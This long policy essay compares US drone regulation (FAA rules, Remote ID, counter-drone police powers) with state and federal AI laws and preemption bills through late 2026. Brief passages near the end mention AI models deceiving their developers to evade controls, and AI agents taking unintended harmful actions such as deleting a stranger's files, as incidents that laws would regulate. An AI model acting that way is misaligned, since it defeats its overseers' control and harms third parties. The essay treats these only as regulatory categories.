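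The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still there on the morning of December 8, a day after the legal deadline. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, the industry's trade group, called for immediate publication of Part 108 and a companion rule, Part 146, for companies that provide services to drone operators. It said operators had built their plans around the timeline and those with waivers needed a clear way to move to the new system. The pilots' association had asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal first, which would delay the rule further.

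Until the rule is final, companies must keep relying on waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates. More than four and a half years have passed since the advisory committee reported. Some of that time went into a real safety problem, since a mistake about right of way could cause a fatal collision. But the delay also favors companies that already have permission and can afford to apply for more. A new company has to go through the process that the FAA called cumbersome in its pilot program report.

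Part 108 would mainly change how much states and cities know about drone flights and how often they have to deal with them. The FAA, not a state or city, would set the conditions for flying beyond visual line of sight. In the Integration Pilot Program and BEYOND, a public body led each team, so at least one government in the area helped plan the flights. A company flying under a general rule like Part 108 would need a local partner much less, although cities would still have influence over takeoff sites.

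The rule would also affect lawsuits over local restrictions. Newton's line-of-sight rule failed in court in 2017 even though it resembled the federal limit at the time. If Part 108 makes flights beyond visual line of sight routine, a citywide ban on them would contradict federal policy much more directly.

Part 108's final wording on preemption could therefore matter as much to a city attorney as its technical requirements. If the final rule, like Part 107, has no preemption clause, states could repeat an argument that helped Texas in the Fifth Circuit. An explicit clause would help drone companies, but a court could still ask whether Congress gave the FAA the power to override the state law.

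## Who identifies and stops a drone that breaks the rules?

The FAA alone enforces federal drone safety rules, but its inspectors seldom see a flight in progress, so they rely on state and local police to find the operator. For years, federal criminal law largely kept those police from jamming or shooting down a dangerous drone. In December 2025 Congress allowed officers who complete federal training to do so, though the FBI's training center had trained only 61 officers by July 1, 2026. The change gave police a role in enforcement but gave states and cities no new power to write flight rules.

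### What police told GAO

Suppose a drone hovers over a street festival. A police officer may be able to arrest the operator under a state law, such as one against assault or criminal trespass. But only the FAA can fine the operator for breaking Part 107 or suspend their pilot certificate, and it cannot delegate those powers to a state. The officer's role in the federal case is to collect evidence and pass it to the FAA.

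GAO examined this arrangement in an October 2019 report. Its staff interviewed safety inspectors at 11 of the FAA's 78 district offices, some of which had acted on many drone cases and others on few. They also spoke to one state or local police agency near each office, interviewed eight of the roughly 15 FAA agents who work with police, and analyzed three years of FAA records. GAO acknowledged that such a small sample could not represent the whole country.

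Inspectors at seven of the 11 offices said police generally gave them the most useful information. One office said police reports usually identify the operator, and an inspector cannot continue without a name. Reports from pilots and air traffic controllers often lack one. Los Angeles International Airport documented 205 reports of nearby drones after April 2016 but managed to contact the operator only once, according to Defense Daily.

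Ten of the 11 police agencies had answered calls about possibly unsafe drones. But nine said their officers did not always know how to respond or what information the FAA wanted. Seven wanted guidance that was simpler or easier to find, and two had received no guidance. The FAA had produced webinars and pocket cards listing what to collect at the scene, but it had only about 15 agents to reach roughly 20,000 police agencies. Five of the agents GAO interviewed each covered at least five states.

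From October 2015 to October 2018, inspectors logged about 5,500 drone incidents and inquiries but completed only about 570 actions. In about 470 of these, inspectors just educated or corrected the operator. The other 98 were 51 fines, ranging from $250 to $55,000, 44 administrative actions such as warning notices, and three suspensions or revocations of pilot certificates.

These totals make the FAA look less active than it was, because the 5,500 entries include general questions from the public and reports nobody could verify. Still, 47 of the 78 offices took five or fewer corrective actions in three years. The most active office took 59, more than twice as many as the next. Its staff said managers had made drones a priority and built relationships with local police.

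The FAA defended its emphasis on education. Its officials had read a few hundred case files and concluded that most operators broke the rules unknowingly. But they had looked only at cases in which someone had identified the operator. People who break the rules on purpose are probably harder to find, so the officials may have overestimated the share of violations that were unintentional.

GAO recommended that the FAA assess its inspectors' need for drone training, tell local police more clearly what it expected of them, and work out what data it needed to judge its oversight. The FAA agreed. It was counting on Remote ID to help officers identify a drone whose operator was out of sight, since better guidance would not help with that.

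### How Remote ID links a drone to its owner

The FAA compares Remote ID to a digital license plate. A drone in flight broadcasts a radio signal with its serial number, location and performance information, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds Federal Aviation Administration drone identification rule* (2022). The signal also gives the position of the operator's controller if Remote ID is built in, or the takeoff point if it comes from an add-on module. A drone without Remote ID may fly only within the operator's sight and in areas the FAA has recognized for such flights. Only community-based organizations, such as the Academy of Model Aeronautics, and educational institutions may request these areas, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*.

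Anyone with a suitable receiver can read a drone's Remote ID signal, but it does not name the drone's owner. To get the name, an officer needs someone to match the serial number with the FAA's registration records. In 2019, even FAA inspectors had to ask one of the agency's police liaison agents to check those records. GAO's *Remote ID Technology for Drones* (2024) shows how a planned police application would access the records through an FAA interface.

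The FAA postponed full enforcement of the Remote ID rule from September 2023 to March 2024 to give manufacturers and operators more time, DroneLife (2024) reported. The police GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and GAO warned that local police might not have the technology to read the signal. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were each developing an application for police, but neither had given a release date, according to StateScoop's *For unauthorized drone investigations, law enforcement needs help with ‘remote ID’*.

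An officer who arrives after the drone has gone may have nothing to trace unless someone nearby was recording its signal. GAO recommended that the FAA find a way to provide drone locations over a network in real time. The system also depends on the operator's cooperation. A tourist who flies too close to a stadium will probably have a drone that broadcasts, but a smuggler can use one that doesn't, or one that was never registered.

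One of GAO's recommendations was that the FAA develop resources to help police use Remote ID. GAO has since marked it as implemented, after the FAA supplied supporting documents in April 2026. A patrol officer may still lack a receiver or a quick way to get a name from the registry.

### The privacy challenge to Remote ID

Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and his equipment company, RaceDayQuads, challenged the Remote ID rule in a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. They called it "constant, warrantless governmental surveillance" that violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Brennan argued that police could follow pilots continuously or find out where they live, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional*. A hobbyist who flies from a back yard, for example, would broadcast something close to a home address.

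In *Brennan v. Dickson*, three judges unanimously upheld the Remote ID rule in July 2022. The opinion, by Judge Cornelia Pillard (2022), opens with the dangers of drones, which can "pry, spy, crash, and drop things". AVweb's *Court Upholds Remote ID For Drones* reports her holding that Remote ID is not a search, because pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their drone systems during flight. She called sharing limited information while a drone is in the air a "far cry" from continuous surveillance. The court also rejected the claim that the FAA had acted arbitrarily. The drone industry's main trade group had filed a brief supporting the agency.

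Pillard's reasoning is persuasive for a drone that anyone can see over a public park, but less so for a pilot standing behind a garden fence. The rule had not yet taken full effect, so the judges could not examine how police used the signals. If a police department stored every drone broadcast over a city for years, a pilot might have a stronger case than Brennan did.

### Why police could not bring drones down

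Even after police identify a drone's operator, they may need to stop the drone from reaching a crowd, and most ways of doing so can break federal criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that an officer who shoots down a drone may violate laws against destroying aircraft, because a drone is legally an aircraft. Jamming its radio link may violate communications laws, and taking over its controls may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Even intercepting its signals to track it may violate the Wiretap Act.

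In 2018, Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from some of these laws so that they could protect certain facilities. The Defense and Energy departments also had authority to act against drones, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). State and local police had no such authority of their own, although some officers served as deputies on FBI task forces. Yet state and local police usually guard public events, prisons and power plants, and respond first when something goes wrong, as Lawfare, a national security law publication, pointed out.

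The SAFER SKIES Act addressed this mismatch. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense authorization law, according to Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law*. Trained state, local, tribal and territorial officers may now track, disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat to people, facilities, major events, critical infrastructure or prisons. Their authority ends on December 31, 2031, according to *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio.

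The act also lets officers who follow the federal rules use their new power even where state law would otherwise forbid it. For example, they could intercept a drone's signals despite a state wiretap statute. It is less clear whether a state could bar its own police from using the power at all.

### Conditions for using the new power

The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026, and accepted public comments on it until September 4. The Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124* sets stricter conditions for disabling a drone than for tracking one.

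| Police action | Federal training | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a drone with cameras or microphones | None | None under this rule |
| Intercept a drone's signals to track it | Online course and test | Approved technology and a signed operations plan |
| Disable a drone or take over its controls | The online course and a two-week residential course | All of the above, a Part 107 pilot certificate, advance notice and a credible threat |

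Officers who will disable drones only at prisons can take a shorter residential course.

A city police department preparing to counter drones at a marathon would first adopt a counter-drone policy and have a lawyer review it. At least 30 days before the race, it would notify federal agencies through an online portal and coordinate with the FAA. If its equipment transmits radio waves, it would also need the FCC's authorization. It would not need approval from the Justice or Homeland Security departments, but the FBI could make it change or postpone the operation if its plan conflicted with a federal one.

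During the race, a certified officer would have to conclude that a particular drone posed a credible threat before acting against it. Earlier intrusions at the same place would not be enough alone. The officer would have to use the least disruptive method that would work and, if time allowed, warn the operator first. The police chief could order the officer not to act, but could not order the officer to bring down a drone the officer considered harmless.

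The department would have to notify the FAA within five minutes of activating the equipment, or as soon as practicable, and file a report within 48 hours of any action against a drone. If a drone threatened someone's life and there was no time to coordinate, certified officers could act first and make the missed notifications within two hours.

Under the rule, contractors may not disable drones, so a stadium owner cannot hire a company to jam them. A small police department without certified officers can ask a neighboring department for help.

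Federal agencies therefore have much more control over police who disable drones than over police who report a careless pilot to the FAA. That is reasonable, because a badly aimed jammer can do more harm than a faulty report. But the training requirement also limits how quickly local enforcement can grow. The 61 officers trained by July 1 came from 46 agencies, about 0.2 percent of the country's roughly 20,000. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at the FBI's training capacity and at whether the cost of attending the two-week course keeps some agencies from sending officers.

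### Drone seizures at the 2026 World Cup

Eleven U.S. cities hosted World Cup matches between June 11 and July 19, 2026. On match days the FAA barred unauthorized drones within three nautical miles of the stadiums and one nautical mile of fan gatherings. Federal agencies had seized more than 700 drones by July 16 (Shepardson, 2026, *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*). The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones (Putman, 2026, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*).

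FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Shepardson that the seizures showed the government "can actually identify the users". The seizures do suggest that it can find many operators when it concentrates people and equipment around a few known sites. But ABC7's *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026) reports that agents took some of the drones directly from operators and intercepted others in the air, so the totals don't show how often agents disabled a drone in flight.

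Not every operator was planning an attack. One Texas man who faced charges had been trying to film a church in Houston, according to *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026).

The tournament was a poor test of the new local powers. The interim rule took effect almost three weeks after the tournament began, and the FBI had its own teams around the stadiums. The FBI had prioritized training officers from host cities, but the seizure totals do not separate seizures by those officers from seizures by federal agents. A county fair or a high school football game is unlikely to get similar federal help.

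### Risks to aircraft and wireless networks

Counter-drone equipment can itself create hazards. The FAA warns in *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* that using it may provoke responses that disrupt air traffic. GAO has recommended that Congress amend the law on counter-drone operations at airports, and that the FAA plan how to assess the technology's effects on aviation. The Transportation Department agreed with the recommendation to the FAA.

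Under the interim rule, police must make reasonable efforts to confirm that a drone is not a known authorized aircraft before disabling it. They may not act if doing so would create a greater risk than the drone itself, through falling debris, lost communications or danger to other aircraft. The rule also requires federal agencies to check radio-emitting equipment for interference before adding it to a list of approved systems.

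These safeguards have gaps. Until the agencies list specific systems in an approved category, trained officers may use unlisted systems from that category if they coordinate in advance. Because the five-minute limit starts when police activate the equipment, air traffic controllers may learn of the jamming only after it has begun. Advance planning should reduce that risk at a marathon, but not in an unforeseen emergency.

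CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, asked the FCC to reconsider its July 2026 decisions on counter-drone equipment, arguing that FCC staff had departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The outcome could directly affect police, because they need the FCC's authorization before using equipment that transmits.

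### Privacy and protest

Police can now intercept a drone's signals without the court order that federal wiretap law would normally require, which raises civil-liberties objections. A captured video feed may show people who have nothing to do with the flight. Police might also use the power against someone filming them at a protest. Civil liberties groups have raised a similar concern in their lawsuit over the FAA's restriction on drone flights near immigration agents.

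Under the interim rule, police may intercept only what they need to deal with the drone, and they must discard irrelevant material as soon as practicable. They must generally delete records of a drone's control signals within 180 days, and may not share those signals for investigations unrelated to drones. They may not treat constitutionally protected activity as evidence of a threat, or use their counter-drone powers "solely" to interfere with it.

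The word "solely" could allow mixed motives. If a journalist's drone entered restricted airspace above a protest, an officer could cite the intrusion as a sign of danger while also wanting to stop the filming. But the officer would need evidence that the drone posed a current risk to disable it. The 180-day limit also has exceptions for investigations, lawsuits and ongoing security operations.

The act's penalties protect federal coordination better than privacy. A police agency that knowingly disables a drone without the required coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation. The act sets no fine for breaking its privacy rules, although federal officials can audit an agency that does so and suspend its authority to act against drones.

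## Who oversees AI in the United States now?

No single government has general authority over AI. Congress has not passed a broad AI law, so most binding rules written specifically for AI come from the states. Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override those rules, but Congress has enacted none of the proposals. Federal oversight of the most advanced models depends largely on the White House, which has used voluntary reviews and set its own deadlines for companies.

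### What the main state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against certain employees who raise safety concerns. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from writing rules on how these companies manage catastrophic risk, much as Michigan bars its local governments from regulating drones.

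New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but generally gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, SB 315. The California and New York laws mainly require companies to disclose their safety plans and follow them. Neither sets a general safety standard that a model must meet.

Colorado instead regulated decisions about individual people. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, calls it the country's first comprehensive state AI statute. The legislature postponed the law until June 30, 2026, and replaced it before that date.

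Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and focuses on transparency and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

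The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) explains that the state's new AI law requires developers to give deployers documentation about their systems, and deployers to notify the people affected. For example, a landlord who used an AI agent to screen tenants would have to tell applicants beforehand and give an explanation to anyone the agent helped to reject. The state attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix an alleged violation before acting against it, but that grace period ends after three years, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

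The phrase "materially influences" will need interpretation. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee approves the recommendation in ten seconds, the software has probably decided the case, but this is less clear if the employee spends an hour on the file. The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 that try to define both material influence and "meaningful human review", and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26.

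### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the U.S. House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, opposed it, while Governor Polis supported it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

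The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. It did not require Congress to write a national law, though its supporters could argue that it gave Congress time to write one.

Republican lawmakers tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). The annual defense bill was one possible way to pass the measure. House members objected in a letter to adding a moratorium to that bill (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without one.

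President Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that called for a uniform and "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The Justice Department established the Task Force in January 2026.

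### Why can't an executive order preempt state law?

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, treaties and federal laws above state law, but not the president's policies. An order can have wider legal force only if it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because he had no such power. No statute lets the president set aside state AI laws in general, and the Senate voted against suspending them five months before Trump signed his order.

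The FAA can cite aviation safety statutes against local drone rules. The Task Force has no comparable AI statute, so to challenge New York's RAISE Act it would have to rely on the Constitution or on a federal law written for another purpose.

A company would struggle to invalidate New York's AI law under the Commerce Clause merely because the law affects models built in California. Courts interpret the clause as limiting state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

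The order can still pressure states, since defending a law in court costs money and a legislature may prefer to avoid a lawsuit. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. The department still had not released the list some weeks after that deadline, when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

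### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the AI model Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law. xAI brought six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. On free speech, xAI argued that the law made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

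xAI (2026) also noted in its complaint that Weiser, its opponent, had called the bill "really problematic" the previous August.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when a state may treat people differently because of traits such as race or sex. The 2024 law required companies to guard against unintentional disparities between groups, and the Justice Department (2026) argued that this pushed them to discriminate to even out their results. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

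The exemption was probably easier to challenge, since it allowed some unequal treatment because of its purpose. The broader argument is harder to make because federal employment law has long allowed claims over hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, and an employer can often respond by dropping a flawed test instead of adjusting scores by race.

The department's press release did not mention the Task Force, although Jenner & Block thought the intervention could well be a result of the president's order. The department did not argue that federal law preempted the Colorado statute, so the case so far provides little evidence about whether the federal government can displace state AI laws in general. A state law on another subject, such as reporting safety incidents, would not raise the same equal-protection question.

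Colorado joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement of the law. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Weiser from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. Because the order is not limited to xAI, one company's lawsuit has paused enforcement against every developer and deployer.

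The pause will probably outlast the new law's effective date. Colorado has until January 1, 2027, to adopt final rules, and xAI then has 28 days to file its request. If the state adopts the rules on that day, xAI can wait until January 29, and the judge will need time to decide. The order also permanently protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur during the pause. If an employer used AI to reject a job applicant in mid-January and gave no explanation, Weiser's office could not punish it later.

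By mid-November 2026 the court had not ruled on any of xAI's claims. EPIC pointed out that SB 26-189 removed many of the disputed provisions, which may leave little of the original case to decide. McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. The lawsuit may have encouraged Colorado to rewrite its law, but Polis and Weiser had both wanted changes well before xAI sued.

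### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

xAI had less success in Minnesota. In May 2026 the state banned AI tools that "nudify" people, meaning that they add realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted was against it. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case.

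xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before Minnesota's ban on AI nudification took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Frank as writing that if xAI had really feared irreparable harm, it would have sued sooner than nearly three months after the law passed. He also found that the public interest strongly favored the state, since xAI did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in limiting nudified images.

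Ellison's office presented the decision as a victory, and in practice it was, because the ban remains in force. But Frank did not say whether the law is constitutional, and a company that challenged a similar law promptly might get a different result. xAI appealed the same day, and Frank then refused to block the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

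Minnesota's law may have changed a national product before the courts have decided whether the law is valid. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines, according to MPR News (2026). eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* warned that people in different states could increasingly find different capabilities and restrictions in the same service. These differences burden companies, but they also suggest that a developer can sometimes comply with one state's rule without changing its product everywhere.

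### The June 2026 draft and its three-year limit on states

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws, which the executive order could not do. Its legislative framework recommended preempting those that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update, a technology news site. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI, but they would still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, control zoning for data centers, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

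Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill on June 4 that used a similar division. For three years, their Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people deploy or use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

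Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft also set federal rules. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, and submit to audits. They would also have had to hire private organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess their safety measures. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes what would have happened to particular state laws:

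| State laws | Treatment under the June draft |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Replaced by similar federal rules, which state attorneys general could help enforce |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content | Preempted in part |
| Laws on deploying or using AI | Preserved |
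| General laws on civil rights, privacy, labor and product liability | Preserved |

Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft made no legal distinction between federalizing laws and preempting them. Under the draft, though, state attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards and received companies' confidential reports. States have no such role under the federal drone safety rules.

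The draft federal rules did not fully match the state laws they would have replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the California and New York laws place some duties on smaller ones. A small company that trained a very large model could have been exempt from both state and federal safety rules. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in that it did not require actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include.

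The boundary between development and deployment would also have caused disputes. California's watermark law applies to popular services already in public use, but Trahan's office listed part of it as a law on development. Or suppose a state required AI shopping agents to get the customer's approval before spending more than $500. The state would call that a rule about use, but a developer that had to retrain its model to comply could call it a rule about development. Courts would have to decide, as they do when a city and the FAA disagree about the purpose of a drone limit.

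On June 16, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but he concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption.

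### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The clause does not appear to cover California's law on training data, which the June draft would have preempted.

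The July bill added the kind of deception that the June draft had left out, if that deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court.

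In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and complained that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report a violation.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The revised bill would set minimum federal rules and leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the June draft would have made the federal rules closer to a maximum.

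### Three federal proposals that keep stronger state laws

Two more proposals with the same approach to state law came out in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and a bipartisan group in the House published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

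| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main federal control |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before a developer may release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

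The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which could apply to an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files while carrying out a customer's request. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which might stop a company from automating that research completely. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues called this delay its biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

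Under any of these proposals, California could keep the parts of SB 53 that are stricter than federal law. New York could still require a report within 72 hours even if federal regulators allowed more time. Companies would get a national minimum standard, but not the uniform rule the White House wanted in March.

None of the three is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees during the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any that have not passed by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

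Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms. In June, Axios had predicted that if they retook the House, federal legislation would probably be based on their own AI framework instead of the bipartisan plan. Their win makes broad preemption less likely, at least for the next two years. A new federal law is still uncertain because President Trump can veto one, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could add a federal standard.

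### Oversight by the White House

The administration has begun to oversee frontier models more closely without a new statute. In early June 2026, Trump signed another executive order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new models. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

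This kind of oversight can start quickly, while Congress is still debating. But it depends on the president's priorities, and the next president could abandon it just as quickly. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same office promotes the AI industry and influences safety tests, a politically connected company might hope for a gentler review.

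### The case for one national rule

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. A developer usually trains one model and offers it nationwide. If California required a particular training method, the developer would probably use it for everyone, and people in Ohio would live under a rule they had no vote on.

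State laws can also burden companies legislators did not have in mind. AB 2013 applies to companies of any size, so startups must publish a summary of their training data, as frontier developers do. Trahan's office argued that a national law could focus on the largest companies and exempt smaller ones. The federal government may also be better able to pay for expertise. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million, and few states are likely to spend that much on testing AI models.

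The case for uniform rules is strongest for how companies train and test frontier models. Even there, the existing conflict is modest, because the California and New York laws require many of the same things. The case would be stronger if several states adopted testing rules that no single model could satisfy all at once. It is much weaker for decisions about jobs or housing, where the people affected live in a particular state and a deployer can change its notices from state to state.

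### The case for state action

States have passed AI laws while Congress has mostly debated them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former member of Congress, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had served as a "backstop" on technology for two decades. He said the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

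Preemption could also take away protections people already have. Tom Kemp, who heads California's privacy agency, said earlier federal proposals would "rob millions of Californians of rights they already enjoy", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. His agency enforces some of those rights, so it has an interest in keeping its authority, but his concern is reasonable when a proposal suspends state rules without replacing them.

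Carson's argument about speed is persuasive for a harm that appears suddenly. According to a report cited by Ellison's office, Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after xAI launched a new editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Minnesota had a ban in force within months. But a state can also act too early, as Colorado did. It passed a broad law in 2024, then postponed and replaced it before it took effect, so companies had two years to prepare for duties they never had to meet.

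The June draft addressed these concerns with a three-year limit, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay involved. It might have, but Congress has often missed or extended its own deadlines. If Congress had done nothing in that time, states would have regained their power over AI development but lost three years of experience in using it.

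## Where does the comparison between drones and AI hold?

The comparison holds for the basic division of authority between federal and state governments. Drones and AI both raise technical safety questions that few states can answer alone, and both affect people in ways that state law has long covered. The comparison is weaker on who should write the national rules, because AI has no agency like the FAA, and on what counts as a local matter, because software can harm people far from where it runs.

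### The argument in five steps

The argument from drones to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Drones and AI are both national industries with local effects.
2. Companies' costs rise when each state or city writes its own rules.
3. Technical safety requires expertise that is easiest to build in the federal government.
4. Local harms require local law.
5. Governments should therefore divide authority over AI by subject, as the FAA does for drones.

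*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) provides much of the evidence for testing these steps. This study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examines how Congress divided authority over earlier technologies, from air travel to genetically modified food.

### Are both industries national?

AI development is more of a national industry than drone flying. A developer spends heavily on research and data centers, then serves the same model cheaply to customers everywhere. Drone businesses are more local, so a drone roof inspector in Tulsa does not compete with one in Boston.

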